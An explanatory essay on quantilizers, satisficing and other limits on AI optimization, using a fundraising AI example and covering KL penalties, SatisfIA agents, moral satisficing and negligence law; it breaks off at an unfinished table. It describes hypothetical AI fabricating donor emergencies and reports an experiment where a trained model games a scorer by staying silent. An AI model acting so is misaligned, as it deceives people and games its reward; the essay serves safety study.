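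The cost bound also limits how much the scoring model's mistakes matter. Suppose the scoring model ranks two typical outputs in the wrong order 1% of the time. Sriraman and Block show that when it picks the best of 10 outputs, the winner's apparent rate of beating a fresh output from the original model exceeds its true rate by at most 10 percentage points. With 100 candidates, the same argument gives no guarantee.

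Sriraman and Block judge a rule by this win rate, and prove that well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate that any method of sampling and scoring can achieve. But a disastrous output lowers the win rate no more than any other lost comparison. In the charity case, best-of-10 beats the human in about 83% of comparisons on true net value, counting ties as half, yet its average result is −2.00 and hers is 4.004. Huang and colleagues instead measure average true reward, which is more relevant when the concern is rare and severe harm, and find that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible average.

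Developers also often limit how far a system drifts from its original model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the system makes each output than the original model did. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

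KL divergence is an average, so a low value doesn't prevent one dangerous output from becoming much more likely. The rule that best trades score against KL divergence multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of its score and then rescales. If the fundraising AI follows this rule with the score and the penalty weighted equally, its KL divergence is 1.39, close to the 1.30 of best-of-10, and it raises slightly more money, 8.78 instead of 8.60. But it fabricates an emergency 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the human, and its expected harm is about 101 instead of 10.6. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each option can become.

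### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

One critic has argued that quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of limiting how much an AI can output. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ options. The critic claims that a q-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output is at most log₂(1/q) bits long. A q of 0.5 corresponds to one bit and a q of 0.001 to about ten.

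The argument works in both directions. A fixed program could print a long list of options sampled from the base distribution. One from the top thousandth will very probably appear among the first few thousand, so a maximizer can do as well as a typical 0.001-quantilizer by naming an entry on the list, which takes about a dozen bits. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random strings of bits, the best plan that a maximizer could describe in ten bits will come up about one time in a thousand, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. AI safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

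The second half of this argument depends on the base distribution being random. If a humanoid robot tried to make coffee by sending random signals to its motors, nearly every attempt would leave it twitching on the floor, and a quantilizer would need an astronomically small q to achieve anything. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with a q of 0.25 that draws on their behavior and ranks success above failure makes coffee every time. This takes only two bits of selection because the people are already skilled.

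The count of bits is therefore correct, but it measures only what the quantilizer adds to its base distribution. Doing much better than that distribution takes more bits, and each one doubles the bound on harm. Twenty bits multiply it by about a million, which is tolerable only if the human's expected harm is less than a millionth of what the designers could accept. A task that no human can do, such as finding a cure for cancer, might need far more selection, and the guarantee would then be worthless. This is the more serious form of the objection, and better ways of drawing from the same base distribution can't remove it.

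### Cutting off the very top

If the worst options tend to score highest, an AI could leave out the very top of the ranking. For example, it might draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the base distribution instead of from the whole top tenth. In the charity case, taking the top 30% of the human's behavior without the top 1% excludes the fabricated emergency and a little of the phone campaign. Every remaining action has a net result of 8, whereas the ordinary 0.3-quantilizer averages 4.68.

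But trimming helps here only because we know the harm is at the very top, and the bound on harm doesn't depend on where the harm is. The trimmed rule draws from 29% of the base distribution, so its bound is 1/0.29, or about 3.4 times the human's harm. An untrimmed quantilizer with a q of 0.29 has the same bound and raises slightly more, 8.36 instead of 8.31. If the harm could be anywhere, trimming lowers the score without improving the guarantee.

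Trimming makes sense if the designers have reason to think the score becomes much less reliable near the top. They might still remove the wrong options, since the smaller fabricated emergency that stays under an upper limit on funds would survive this cut too.

If designers knew exactly how large the errors in the score were and how often they occurred, they could calculate the best percentile and have the AI always choose the option there instead of drawing at random. However, small mistakes about the rarest errors, which are the hardest to measure, can change that percentile a great deal.

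Without that knowledge, always taking the option at the 99th percentile gives up the guarantee. For the fundraising AI, that option is the phone campaign, so it would run one every time, ten times as often as the human. Real options are much more finely divided. A human might write a particular letter, word for word, only once in a billion tries. An AI that always sent that letter would make it a billion times more likely, and the bound on harm would allow a billion times the human's average.

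## Cutoffs by rank and thresholds by value

Designers can define the acceptable options by value or by rank. A value threshold is the amount of value an option must reach, such as a funds score of 7. A rank cutoff is a position in a ranking of the alternatives, such as the top 30% of what a careful human would do. In the charity example the two standards accept the same actions, but only because exactly 30% of the human's actions happen to score at least 7. With a different threshold or different scores, they could accept different actions.

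### What each standard guarantees

Suppose the AI draws actions at random from the human's behavior and takes the first one that meets a threshold. The table shows how the level of the threshold affects the AI's selection.

| Threshold | Share of the human's actions that pass | Most that the AI can multiply an action's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 8.5 | 10% | 10 times |
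| 10 | 0.1% | 1000 times |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 8.5 makes the AI select three times as hard. Raising it by the same amount again, to 10, makes it select a hundred times harder still, and the AI then behaves as a maximizer. Raising it from 5.5 to 7.5 has no effect, because no action scores between those numbers. The designers can't work out these effects from the threshold alone, because the effects depend on how often the human reaches each score.

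Selection can also get stronger while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose that in a lean month, when donors have little to spare, every action except the fabricated emergency raises half as much as usual. In a rich month those actions raise twice as much as usual. The emergency always raises 12, and the hidden harms stay the same.

| Month | Rule | Chance of a fabricated emergency | Expected funds | Net result |
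|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Threshold of 7 | 100% | 12 | −988 |
| Lean | Top 30% | 0.33% | 4.19 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | Either | 0.33% | 8.34 | 4.68 |
| Rich | Threshold of 7 | 0.14% | 12.85 | 11.28 |
| Rich | Top 30% | 0.33% | 16.65 | 12.98 |

In the lean month only the emergency reaches 7, so the AI with a threshold rejects everything else until it draws the emergency. The rank cutoff still limits selection as much as before, but almost everything in the top 30% now falls short of 7, so a charity that needs 7 to pay its rent probably won't be able to pay it.

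In the rich month, the rank cutoff excludes the ordinary appeal, which now raises 10 and would have been enough. This more than doubles the chance of a fabricated emergency. The extra money is worth that added risk if the charity has a use for it, as assumed in the net results, but not if the charity needed only 7.

### When no option is good enough

Some animals also take more risks when they expect too little food. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites foraging studies in which these animals tend to prefer variable sources, which may be their only chance of getting enough, while animals that expect enough tend to prefer reliable ones.

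Some learning algorithms have the same tendency by design. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) describes a rule under which the agent raises its estimates of actions it has seldom tried until some action exceeds its target, and then becomes cautious. This is a sensible way to explore when the worst an untried action can do is waste a turn. In the charity case, it could raise the agent's estimate of fabricating an emergency, because that action has the shortest record.

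*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a simpler rule, which picks an action at random whenever every action's average reward is below the target. If the charity AI did this with equal odds for each of its five actions, it would fabricate an emergency a fifth of the time.

An algorithm with a well-chosen target can spend less time exploring than one that looks for the best action. But according to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, it keeps exploring if the target is too high. One remedy is for the agent to adjust the target to what it observes, as Simon's house seller does when no good offers arrive. This would help the charity AI in the lean month, but a threshold that falls whenever results are poor no longer guarantees a minimum result. If it falls until 30% of the human's actions pass, it has become a rank cutoff.

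### Good enough in morality

Moral philosophers who accept satisficing face a similar choice. Peter Vallentyne, in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), argues that morality requires us only to promote value sufficiently, which could mean reaching a certain amount of value, a certain share of the best option's value or a certain rank among the options.

Hurka distinguishes two views of when an outcome is good enough in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. On the absolute view, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of good. On the comparative view, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Turri takes the comparative view, since he judges an outcome relative to the alternatives available at the time. Hurka finds both ideas in Slote's work.

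The two views agree that the agent need not do the best when things are bad and she can at most bring them a little above the level. They disagree in the moral equivalent of a lean month, when nothing she does can bring things up to the level. The absolute view then requires her to do everything she can, as maximizing would, while the comparative view requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. In the equivalent of a rich month, when things are already above the level, the absolute view requires nothing of her and the comparative view still requires that share.

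Hurka finds the comparative view unacceptable for values like happiness, because it would permit you to relieve only part of a person's intense pain even if you could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything. This is close to Bradley's objection about gratuitously preventing good, and a theory that takes the agent's burdens into account can answer it in the same way. Hurka thinks the absolute view does worse than the comparative view for achievement. Someone with Bach's talent could reach any ordinary level with little effort, and would then have no duty to develop that talent further.

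A share also depends on where the scale starts. An outcome worth 95 is 95% as good as one worth 100, but if the situation was already worth 90, the agent has achieved only half of the possible improvement. Hurka avoids this by taking a share of the improvement. A quantilizer uses scores only to rank actions, so it needs no starting point, and doubling every score would leave its choices unchanged.

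Railton suggests a standard based on other people's behavior. In a remark quoted by Chappell, he says we call an act wrong only when it falls far enough below normal expectations to deserve real criticism. This standard can rise over time. *Progressive Consequentialism* (Jamieson and Elliot 2009) cites John Stuart Mill's view that once an uncommon virtue becomes common, people start to see it as an obligation.

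The standards react differently when the set of options changes.

| Standard | A much better option appears | The best option disappears | One option splits into several equally good versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute level | Options that reach the level still pass | No effect if another option reaches the level | No effect |
| A share of the best | Options that passed may fail | Options that failed may pass | No effect |
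| What most people do | No effect until people take it up | No effect until people's results get worse | No effect |
| A quantilizer's cutoff | No effect unless the trusted source would choose it | Options just below the cutoff may pass | No effect |

For example, suppose a fundraiser can send a letter worth 5 or one worth 8, and then learns of one worth 20. If the standard is a fixed value of 5, both original letters still pass. If it is half the value of the best letter, it rises from 4 to 10 and both fail.

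A moral theory could also use rank directly and permit only the top tenth of the available acts. But which acts are permitted would then depend on how the acts are counted. If someone is choosing among ten letters to send, only the best one is permitted. If they add ten terrible letters, the second-best letter is permitted too, even though nobody would send the terrible ones. If they then write the best letter in four equally good wordings, the second-best letter is no longer permitted.

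A quantilizer avoids this because it ranks options but measures the top group by probability. Terrible letters that the human would never send have zero probability, so they don't affect the result. The four wordings share the best letter's probability, just as the ten versions of the fabricated emergency did.

Removing an option does affect a quantilizer, because the human has to do something else instead. Suppose the law bans phone campaigns and her other actions become proportionally more common. The top 30% now includes some ordinary appeals, and the chance of a fabricated emergency rises from 0.33% to 0.37%. For the AI with a threshold of 7, the chance rises to 0.50%, because only the well-researched appeal and the fabricated emergency still pass.

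### Where to draw the line

Jamieson and Elliot object that any such line is arbitrary. If an act is right when it achieves 20% of the best, they ask, why not 19.9% or 20.1%? They propose that a right act is one that improves the world, which seems a more natural standard. But they reject the simplest version, which measures improvement from the world's value at the time of the act. If the world is about to get much better anyway, the agent need only avoid undoing the gain. If a catastrophe is coming, she may have to make an enormous effort just to bring the world above where it started. The charity AI's threshold is similarly easy to meet in a rich month and extremely demanding in a lean one.

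Chappell replies that the line stops looking arbitrary once we say what it is for. It could mark the point where an agent's other reasons outweigh her moral reasons to do more, or the point below which she deserves blame. AI designers can also choose in a principled way, by basing a rank cutoff on the greatest harm they can't rule out and a threshold on what the task needs, such as the charity's rent.

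A threshold can be a bad goal even when it is set in the right place. Chappell accepts Norcross's point that it is better for Joe to give an extra $500 than for Jane to give an extra $499, even if Jane's gift would turn a wrong act into a right one. The AI with a threshold of 7 instead counts a campaign that raises 6.9 as no better than one that raises nothing, so in the lean month it rejects every modest campaign and holds out for the emergency.

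### Aspiration-based agents

Heitzig's SatisfIA project designs agents whose targets have an upper as well as a lower limit. In Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the designers choose one or more measures and a range of acceptable values for their expected totals, which is the agent's aspiration. An agent told to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each has to end up with ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture, and spend no more than ten euros, so it has no reason to buy an eleventh piece.

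With a single measure, the agent first works out the highest and lowest average totals it could achieve. It can then hit any average in between by choosing at random, with the right odds, between the plans that produce those two extremes. SatisfIA warns that an agent required to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, since the average temperature would be right.

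The actual design therefore has the agent look for intermediate actions and revise its target after each step. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three, and it can buy one or two packs. Walking always gets it there in time, while public transport does so only two times out of three. Suppose its target is an average of three apples.

- If it walks, it can bring home 3 to 6 apples. It keeps the target of 3 and buys one pack.
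- If it takes the bus, it can average 2 to 4 apples, and 3 is halfway between. So if it arrives in time, it aims halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5, and tosses a coin between one pack and two. Its average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

If no single action fits the target, the agent mixes one that falls short with one that overshoots. To average one apple, it could stay at home two thirds of the time and otherwise walk to the market for a pack of three. With several measures, it needs one more reference plan than it has measures.

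Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will be in the target range if the range is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The guarantee covers only the average. For example, an agent that takes the bus comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time, for an average of 3.

Usually very few plans maximize a score, but many meet a target, so an agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest considering how unpredictable the agent could make the world from the state it is about to enter, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. They also suggest considering how far its behavior departs from a default it might have learned by watching people.

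SatisfIA gives an example in which simple criteria fail. An agent must have fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A criterion that penalizes the agent when its target is close to the limit of what it could still achieve makes it harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. A criterion that penalizes large daily changes makes it do nothing for four days, so it must harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria look only one step ahead. SatisfIA recommends others that look further, but warns that strictly minimizing any combined safety score would turn that score into another misspecified objective.

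If the top of the range is the highest achievable total, the target amounts to "at least this much" and the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the range can narrow as the agent acts, so the range may later exclude the maximum. Dima and colleagues say that quantilizing is not a special case of their method, though with a single measure, passing on the target in a different way would produce quantilizing.

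A target range limits the result but not how selective the AI must be to reach it. Suppose the fundraising AI must average between 7 and 10. In an ordinary month it can do this with well-researched appeals alone. In the lean month only a fabricated emergency, which raises 12, brings in more than 4.5, so the AI must fabricate one at least a third of the time (1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 7). Safety criteria can't prevent this, because they are applied only to plans that meet the target.

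The method also lets the designers limit the probability of an unwanted event. If they thought to cap the chance of a fabricated emergency at 1%, the AI could average at most about 4.6 in the lean month. No plan would then meet both conditions, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Combining the standards

Designers could require an action to meet both a rank cutoff and a minimum value, and have the AI do nothing or ask the charity's director when no action meets both. But in the lean month, only the fabricated emergency is in the top 30% and scores more than 7. An AI that lists the actions meeting both requirements and then picks from the list will therefore fabricate an emergency every time.

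One solution is to draw an action from the top 30% and, if it scores below 7, ask the director. Another is to keep the rule of taking the first draw that reaches 7, but ask the director instead if fewer than 30% of the human's actions would reach 7. The table gives the chance of a fabricated emergency under each rule.

| Rule | Lean month | Ordinary month | Rich month |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the actions that pass both tests, then pick one | 100% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
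| Draw from the top 30%, then ask if the action scores below 7 | 0.33%, and otherwise asks | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Ask unless 30% of the human's actions reach 7 | 0%, because it always asks | 0.33% | 0.14% |

Checking what share of the human's actions pass works best here, because the AI becomes less selective when good results are easy to get and stops when they are rare. However, the AI has to estimate that share. If it samples 100 actions in an ordinary month, almost half the time fewer than 30 will pass, and it will ask the director unnecessarily. Asking only when fewer than 20 pass would nearly always avoid this, but would let the AI cause up to about five times the human's harm instead of 3.3 times.

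A moral threshold, by contrast, usually requires the best available act when no act reaches it. This makes sense if the agent's values are right and the problem is her situation. But in the charity case, the available act that the AI scores highest is the emergency. An option that reaches the minimum when ordinary behavior can't is suspicious.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper on objectives for advanced AI systems, proposes an earlier filter, in which the system removes actions that break constraints such as privacy, legality or honesty before weighing its preferences among the rest. If no actions are left, or the system can't tell which constraints apply, the paper treats withholding an answer as a legitimate choice. SatisfIA describes a similar filter for safety criteria, which removes options that fail one criterion before applying the next. A good result on one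 criterion then can't make up for a bad one on another, as it could if the agent added the results together. A rule against lying to donors would exclude the emergency, but only if someone had thought to include that rule. Each extra filter also makes it more likely that no option passes.

If the AI asks, it stops being useful when the work is hardest. In the lean month it would ask almost every time, and the director would have to do the work herself or lower the minimum to 4, which would let the well-researched appeal through. She might also approve a bad plan because the AI has told her that nothing else will pay the rent.

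Doing nothing isn't always safe either. The robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine can't wait whenever no option meets its standard, because her condition may get worse. The designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do if nobody answers, and they need to choose that default as carefully as the rest of the rule.

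## Human behavior and the reasonable person as baselines

A quantilizer needs a baseline of trusted behavior. In the charity example, a table gave the careful human's habits, but real designers have to find a trusted source of options, such as records of what people have done or a model that predicts what they would do. Courts also need a baseline when they decide whether someone took enough care, but they use a different kind, the conduct of an imagined reasonable person.

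### What a baseline must do

The cost bound is the baseline's expected harm divided by q, so the baseline must do little harm on average, even counting its rarest actions. It must also include useful options often enough. Suppose the charity's director can tolerate 2 units of expected harm per campaign. The careful human causes 1.099 on average, so q must be at least about 0.55. The well-researched appeal and the phone campaign together make up 29.9% of the careful human's behavior, so the AI can use them at most 54% of the time. If she wrote a well-researched appeal only one time in a thousand, the AI could do so at most one time in 550.

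Doing nothing is the simplest baseline. It does no harm in the charity case, but a quantilizer that draws from it can only do nothing. Mixing in some human behavior doesn't help either. Suppose the baseline does nothing 90% of the time and copies the human otherwise. Its expected harm falls to a tenth of hers, or 0.11, but the AI needs a q of 0.03 to select the same actions as a 0.3-quantilizer of her behavior. The bound on expected harm is still 0.11/0.03, or about 3.7.

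A baseline also needs some variety. If a model could predict exactly which letter the human would send, a quantilizer would send that letter whatever the value of q. Ideally, the variety comes from real differences in what she would do on different days, or among several people the designers trust. It can also come from the model's uncertainty about her, in which case some of the options may be things she would never do.

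### Drawing on a record

Designers could let the AI repeat actions from a record of the human's last hundred campaigns. There is about a 90% chance that the record contains no fabricated emergency, in which case the AI can't fabricate one. But if the record contains one, it makes up 1% of the record, and a 0.3-quantilizer would choose it 3.3% of the time. Averaged over all the records the designers might have collected, the risk is still 0.33%, the same as if they knew her habits exactly. Unless they can recognize the emergency as harmful, they won't know whether their record contains a harmful action.

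A record is also useless in a situation it doesn't cover. For example, a letter about last spring's flood won't raise money for this winter's heating fund. For most purposes, the AI needs a model that uses the record to predict what the human would do now.

### Predicting a trusted person

Suppose the human never fabricates an emergency, and a model learns to predict her behavior from a thousand of her campaigns. A good predictor should still give a fabricated emergency some probability. The rule of succession, a simple statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts it at 1 in 1002. A 0.3-quantilizer of her real behavior would do at most 0.33 units of harm on average, all of it from phone campaigns. A 0.3-quantilizer of the predictor's output would do about 3.7.

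*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap can undermine the KL penalties that developers use to keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The original version only predicts human text, and developers hope that a system that stays close to it will also stay close to people. But training a predictor only ensures that it gives a high probability to what people actually do. It may also give some probability to things people would never do. An AI that copied the fundraiser's predictor exactly would have zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from her, because it would sometimes do something she never does.

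The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about the human expressible as a computer program. Each extra bit of code halves a program's starting weight. Every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever maximizes the score. For example, the twin might predict that the fundraiser will behave as usual until someone donates gold coins, and will then raise money by any means available.

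If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. It keeps that share however long the record becomes, because both hypotheses fit the record equally well until someone donates gold coins. After that, an AI can switch entirely to maximizing with a KL divergence of about 14 units, the natural logarithm of a million. The simplest event that has never happened gets more complicated as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

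The theorem is about limits on KL divergence, and a quantilizer is less exposed to the problem it describes. With a q of 0.1, a quantilizer would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior only to one in 100,000. It could switch to that behavior entirely only if q were as low as a millionth, but difficult tasks might call for a q that low.

No real computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model playing the student. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The researchers capped the AI's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 units per conversation.

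With the larger budget, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing back, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit within the conversation's maximum length. The AI used much of its budget at the start, but after a few empty turns the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With the smaller budget, the AI was only partly silent. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that judged pairs of conversations, preferred the base model's teaching to the trained AI's 89% of the time for the larger budget and 85% for the smaller.

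A budget of 10 allows an AI to switch to behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the AI had probably moved further from human behavior than its budget suggests. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, which says that the best-scoring strategies are easy to switch to because they are simple. Silence would be simple whether or not it scored well. The harm was mild, but the experiment shows an AI amplifying a behavior that a model that predicts human behavior had failed to rule out.

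### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen had developed earlier with other coauthors. It considers every hypothesis about the human that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do. The table shows an example with three plausible hypotheses about the fundraiser.

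| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly nothing | 30% | 28% | 35% | 28% |
| Ordinary appeal | 40% | 42% | 35% | 35% |
| Well-researched appeal | 20% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Pushy phone campaign | 10% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Fabricated emergency | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Ask the human | | | | 8.1% |

If one of the three hypotheses is true, the imitator never takes an action more often than the human would. A quantilizer that samples from the imitator would then take each action at most 1/q times as often as the human does, so the original bound holds again. Consensus sampling, which combines several AI models, also relies on the lowest probabilities the models assign.

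The imitator asks less often as it learns, and the chance of asking eventually falls to zero. However, no computer could run this version either, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the whole group might miss the hypothesis that matters.

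### Language models as a baseline

A language model trained only to predict human text gives designers a distribution they can sample from. The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a given task. A sample would be roughly as safe and useful as the plan of a randomly chosen person who believes, perhaps wrongly, that they are good.

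Designers could ask a model for the work of an extremely capable person, or draw many samples and keep the best, but both would make the output riskier. A model asked for a brilliant biologist's work might at first produce work like that of living biologists, but with harder selection it might produce work that none of them could do, or the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The post concludes that quantilizing makes a language model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful. Taking the best of a thousand samples also gives only ten bits of selection for a thousand times the computing, and developers might gain more from training a bigger model.

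A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, which seems fair, but thought the greater danger was that the training text might itself be unsafe. Swindlers write some of the fundraising appeals on the internet. If 2% of the appeals a model learned from were fake emergencies, its baseline harm from these alone would be 20 in the units of the charity example, and a 0.3-quantilizer would do 67. Designers who want a model to have a careful fundraiser's habits can't get them by training it on an average of everyone's appeals.

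### When ordinary behavior is a poor guide

Even exact knowledge of a trusted person's habits may not be enough to make a quantilizer safe. Jessica Taylor worried about butterfly effects, the large and unforeseeable consequences of small acts. As in the earlier case of hidden gains and losses, the good and bad effects of the person's actions may cancel out, while a quantilizer keeps the bad effects without the good ones to offset them. The cost bound counts only the bad effects, which could be enormous.

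The result depends on whether the score is related to these distant effects. If it isn't, the top 30% of her letters have the same mixture of good and bad effects as the rest, and the effects still cancel on average. If the letters that raise the most money tend to have bad long-term effects, selection keeps the harm and loses the benefits. The designers can't tell which is true, so the bound gives them no reassurance, although the AI may do no worse than the human.

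Scale causes a different problem, because the harm of an action can depend on how many others are doing the same thing. Suppose a town has a hundred charities whose fundraisers each run a phone campaign in 9.9% of weeks. A resident gets about ten calls a week and puts up with them. If every charity uses a 0.3-quantilizer, she gets 33 calls a week and may stop answering the phone, so that she misses calls from the hospital. Each quantilizer stays within its limit, but that limit was based on the harm a call did when calls were rarer.

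A single AI can do the same by working faster than a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that AI agents could let malicious people carry out plans at greater speed and scale, and an honest charity's AI could also write fifty thousand letters in a day. Each letter might be one that a human would have written, but no human could write that many in a day, so designers would exclude this if they defined the baseline by a person's whole day of work.

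### The reasonable person

In US law, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, the usual test of a breach is what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, and a jury ordinarily decides this.

The reasonable person isn't the average person. Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that an average person may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable one would not take that risk. The standard also isn't lowered for a less intelligent defendant. In the English case Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), a man built a haystack on the edge of his land, ignored his neighbor's warnings that it could catch fire, and said he would chance it. When it burned down the neighbor's property, he pleaded that he hadn't been intelligent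 enough to foresee the danger, and the court rejected the defense.

Common practice can be evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted radios. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), AI developers who follow accepted professional practice may have a defense, but only if the practice stands up to "logical scrutiny".

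Judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a formula from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. The law therefore involves a kind of satisficing, because nobody has to prevent every accident. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this to developers, who may stop improving a system when further training would cost more than it is worth.

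The harm must also be foreseeable, though only in kind. Rane describes a 1949 case in which a company let a worker clean coin-operated machines with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat's part in it was not. Rane and Herbosch both conclude that people who deploy AI can't excuse themselves by saying it is unpredictable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether foreseeability suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict and observe. Herbosch also accepts that more autonomous future agents might cause kinds of harm that nobody could foresee.

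### A reasonable person or a reasonable AI

An AI can't be careless in the way a person can, so legal scholars disagree about what to compare it with. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the people and companies behind an AI should be held to objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind, and that using an AI instead of a human agent shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. On this view, the charity would owe its donors at least as much care as it did when a person wrote the letters.

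Human care may be too low a standard where AI can do better. In Herbosch's example, a doctor who relies on an AI that outperforms human doctors may still be negligent if the doctor could easily have used a better AI. But Herbosch doesn't think a developer is negligent just because its agent fails to beat humans or competitors, since the agent may be useful for other reasons, such as being easier to get. *Governing AI Agents* considers a higher standard for agents built for a particular field, but warns that this standard might drive the best-resourced developers out of those fields.

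Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that an algorithm be considered negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and algorithms doing the same thing. Suppose humans drive 90 million miles with one accident per million miles, and AI systems drive 10 million miles with 0.5 accidents per million. The combined rate is 0.95 per million, so a new system with a rate of 0.97 would fail the test even though it is safer than human drivers. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles at the same accident rates, the combined rate falls to 0.55.

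Diamantis's legal test is statistical, like a quantilizer's baseline, but stricter. The careful human's campaigns do harm 10% of the time, counting both phone campaigns and fabricated emergencies. A 0.3-quantilizer's campaigns do harm a third of the time, so it would be negligent by this test even though it stayed within the cost bound. The test would also count an annoying phone call the same as a faked disaster, unless courts weighted injuries by severity.

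### Conventional and justified conduct

A quantilizer's baseline measures how common an action is, while the reasonable-person standard concerns whether someone could justify it. The two usually agree, since justified actions are often common and most people don't commit fraud. The table shows where they differ, and its last row adds an action to the charity example.

| Action | How often the careful human does it | How often a 0.3-quantilizer does it | Would a reasonable person do it? |
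|---|---|---|---|
| Well-researched appeal | 20% | 67% | Yes |
| Pushy phone campaign | 9.9% | 33% | Depends on how she runs it |
| Fabricated emergency | 0.1% | 0.33% | No |
| Returning a gift that a confused donor made by mistake | Rarely | Never | Yes |

The phone campaign is conventional, so the quantilizer uses it freely. Under Hand's formula, it is unclear whether the campaign is careless, because replacing it with the well-researched appeal would lose the charity 1 in funds and prevent 1 unit of harm, which are equal. But if the charity could prevent most of the harm at almost no cost by not calling people who have asked it to stop, leaving out that precaution would be careless, however many other charities leave it out too.

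The fabricated emergency is rare, and a quantilizer only keeps it fairly rare, whereas a reasonable person would never do it. It clearly fails Hand's formula, since honesty costs the charity 4 in funds and prevents a loss of 1000. But the law doesn't rest on the formula alone. Even if the emergency raised more than it cost the donors, it would still be fraud, and the charity's good use of the money would be no defense.

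An AI can do this kind of thing without being asked. *AI Agents and the Law* mentions a hypothetical agent that is asked how to avoid a boring lecture and phones in a bomb threat. Fraud normally requires intent, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would let a victim's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness whenever an AI behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. He would also extend the duty of care to cover economic losses from such behavior. This matters to cheated donors because negligence law sometimes limits claims for purely financial losses.

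The last row shows a different fault in the quantilizer. Returning a gift reduces the total raised, so this action ranks at the bottom and the AI never takes it, although the human does when she should. A reasonable person may have to return a gift. A quantilizer that selects from a trusted person's behavior can therefore exclude the actions that made her trustworthy.

### Using the legal test as a filter

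Designers could combine the two baselines by removing from the human's behavior every action a reasonable person wouldn't take, and then quantilizing the rest. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue for something similar in high-stakes settings such as government, where they want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The table shows the effect on the charity AI, first with a perfect filter and then with one that misses 1% of fabricated emergencies.

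| Rule | Expected funds | Expected harm | Net result |
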